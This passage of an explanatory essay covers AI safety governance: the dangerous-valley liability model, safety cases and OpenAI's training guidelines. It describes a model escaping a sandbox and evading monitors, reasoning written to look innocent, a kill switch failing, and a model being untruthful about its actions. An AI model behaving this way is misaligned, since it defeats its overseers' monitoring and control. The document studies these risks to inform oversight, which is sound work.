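The same technique often makes models both safer and more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to refuse harmful requests and also to write better summaries. Customers pay more for the improved model, and the developer can spend the money on a more powerful successor. Because companies already have good reasons to fund research that makes products more useful, Guest and colleagues want governments and charities to concentrate on work that mainly reduces risk, such as detecting when a model behaves in an unfamiliar way. They would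 also consider sharing some findings only with people who build safeguards, though they accept that this makes the research harder to check.

A partial fix can also create a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. An AI model's safety tests can mislead developers in a similar way. OpenAI writes that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so developers need to release models gradually and be able to pause them or undo a release.

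Mechanisms for stopping a model can also fail. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic kill switch didn't work, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Governance can help by requiring outside audits and regular tests of kill switches.

Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023 without fixing it first. Existing techniques could probably have made it behave better, but they might not have worked on more capable systems. Its strange behaviour alerted the public to the problem and did little harm. This reasoning is fair for a chatbot that only insulted people, but it would be a terrible policy to apply it to a model that can attack hospitals, because the harm could be severe.

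The **bad principal problem** is that alignment makes an AI system do what its developer wants, even if the developer wants to do harm. A dictator could use a well-aligned system for mass surveillance with less fear that it would malfunction. The problem doesn't arise when an honest developer has a malicious customer, because a better-aligned model is more likely to refuse the customer. But a criminal who obtains the weights can retrain the model to serve him. Making models more obedient doesn't solve this, so alignment researchers depend on measures that keep chips and weights away from malicious people.

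### The dangerous valley

The remaining problem, the **dangerous valley**, can arise even with a developer who means no harm and judges the risk correctly. Suppose releasing a model earns the developer 100. An accident would cost society 1,000, but the developer would bear only 200 of that. If p is the probability of an accident, the expected results are

developer: 100 − 200p

society: 100 − 1,000p

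The developer gains from a release if the risk is below 50%, but society gains only if it is below 10%. The valley is the range between 10% and 50%.

| Accident risk | Developer expects | Society expects | Does the developer release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −20 | −500 | No |
| 30% | +40 | −200 | Yes |
| 5% | +90 | +50 | Yes |

When the risk is 60%, the developer holds the model back out of self-interest. Then its researchers find a better alignment method that halves the risk to 30%. The developer now expects to gain 40, so it releases the model, and society's expected loss is 200. The research made the model safer but left everyone else worse off, because the developer would not have released the model at the original risk.

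If the developer were liable for the whole 1,000, its calculation would be the same as society's. It would expect to lose 200 by releasing the model at a 30% risk, so it would wait until the risk fell below 10%. It would also have a reason to pay for the research needed to lower the risk that far.

This doesn't work if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes. Guest and colleagues propose other remedies, including a licence that lets a regulator block a release and a windfall clause, which Tan also suggests. If the clause let the developer in the example keep only 50 of its 100, the developer would release the model only if the risk were below 25%, so it would not release it at 30%. To lower that limit to society's 10%, the clause would have to let the developer keep only 20. The developer might then have little reason to build the model.

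The example leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain is worth another 100, society benefits from a release at any risk below 20%. Developers are right to raise this point, and a regulator that ignored it would block some useful models. But it doesn't justify a release at a 30% risk.

The number of developers matters as well. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models with a true accident risk of 60%, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking that the risk is low enough. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is

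1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

For this reason, Guest and colleagues also want to limit how many people can release such a model, for instance by protecting weights from theft. They recognise that restricting access to computing resources could concentrate power.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Technical work supplies the evidence for a safety case, and governance determines how much risk is acceptable and who decides whether the argument is good enough.

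Suppose a developer wants to show that a model won't attack outside computers during training. It estimates a 10% chance that the model will try, a 5% chance that an attempt gets out of the sandbox (the isolated environment where the model runs), and a 20% chance that the monitoring system misses the escape until it is too late. If the three are independent, the chance of a successful attack is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1%,

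or one training run in 1,000. But a model capable enough to escape the sandbox may also be capable enough to avoid the monitor. If every model that escapes also evades the monitor, the chance rises to 0.5%, or one run in 200. A reviewer should therefore spend as much time on the assumption of independence as on the individual numbers.

OpenAI proposed a version of this after the summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

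The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the technical part of the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, test the sandbox by having models try to break out of it, and keep records that nobody can alter. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically and alert a staff member.

The guidelines also tell developers not to let automated graders see a model's written reasoning. If graders reward reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to write it while doing something else, which would make a monitor that reads the reasoning useless.

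In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi says that staff should write down their objections before a run starts, and that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve the run. He also wants the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto. This addition is sensible, because three senior managers may face the same pressure to release a model on time.

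The September guidelines covered only training with reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that each model needed a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI allows for oversight by a safety committee of its foundation's board, but it still judges its own safety cases.

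Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork and missed the fire hazard, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying must be safe.

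OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. The team will examine four claims that together come close to outlining a safety case: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

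OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall short of Altman's September promise, which he took to mean that evaluators would get the same access as employees.

A law could give safety cases more force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's models under both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI added its new safety case requirement to that framework, skipping a safety case could become a breach of California law, so the company may prefer to keep the requirement in a blog post.

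### Which should come first?

Some people think rules are of little use until researchers solve alignment. A law can require companies to build only controllable AI, but it can't supply the method for doing so. Thezvi thinks that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would not give a developer an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI's leaders say in Anews that a system designed to follow human intentions could still be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

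This is a serious objection to rules that approve such systems based on today's tests, but a much weaker one to rules that make companies wait, since a developer can stop a training run without solving alignment. It also doesn't apply to dangers that engineers already know how to reduce. X could have blocked Grok from undressing real people in images without solving alignment, but it didn't do so until regulators and the public complained.

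Others have the opposite worry, that companies won't use good alignment methods unless rules make them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that even if researchers solved alignment, competition would push companies to give AI systems more and more autonomy and take people out of decisions. The market does reward some alignment. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra was sometimes untruthful with users about what it had done, and few customers would want a model that does this. But safeguards that protect only people other than customers depend more on rules.

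Others fear that rules will work well but serve the wrong aims. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, is suspicious of AI companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption from competition law at the same time. Fladgate quotes his warning that this could look like "moat digging", meaning that leading companies would use safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's view that standards can define what counts as good safety evidence. That would be useful, but three large companies could also set requirements that only large companies can afford to meet.

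Governments can misuse the same tools. A filter that blocks instructions for a weapon can block criticism of a government just as easily, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Better technical control increases this danger by making censorship cheaper and more reliable. Lawmakers can limit it by naming specific harms, such as help with a biological weapon, because a general duty to make AI "safe" would give whoever is in power far more discretion over what to block. They can also let courts review what regulators order companies to block.
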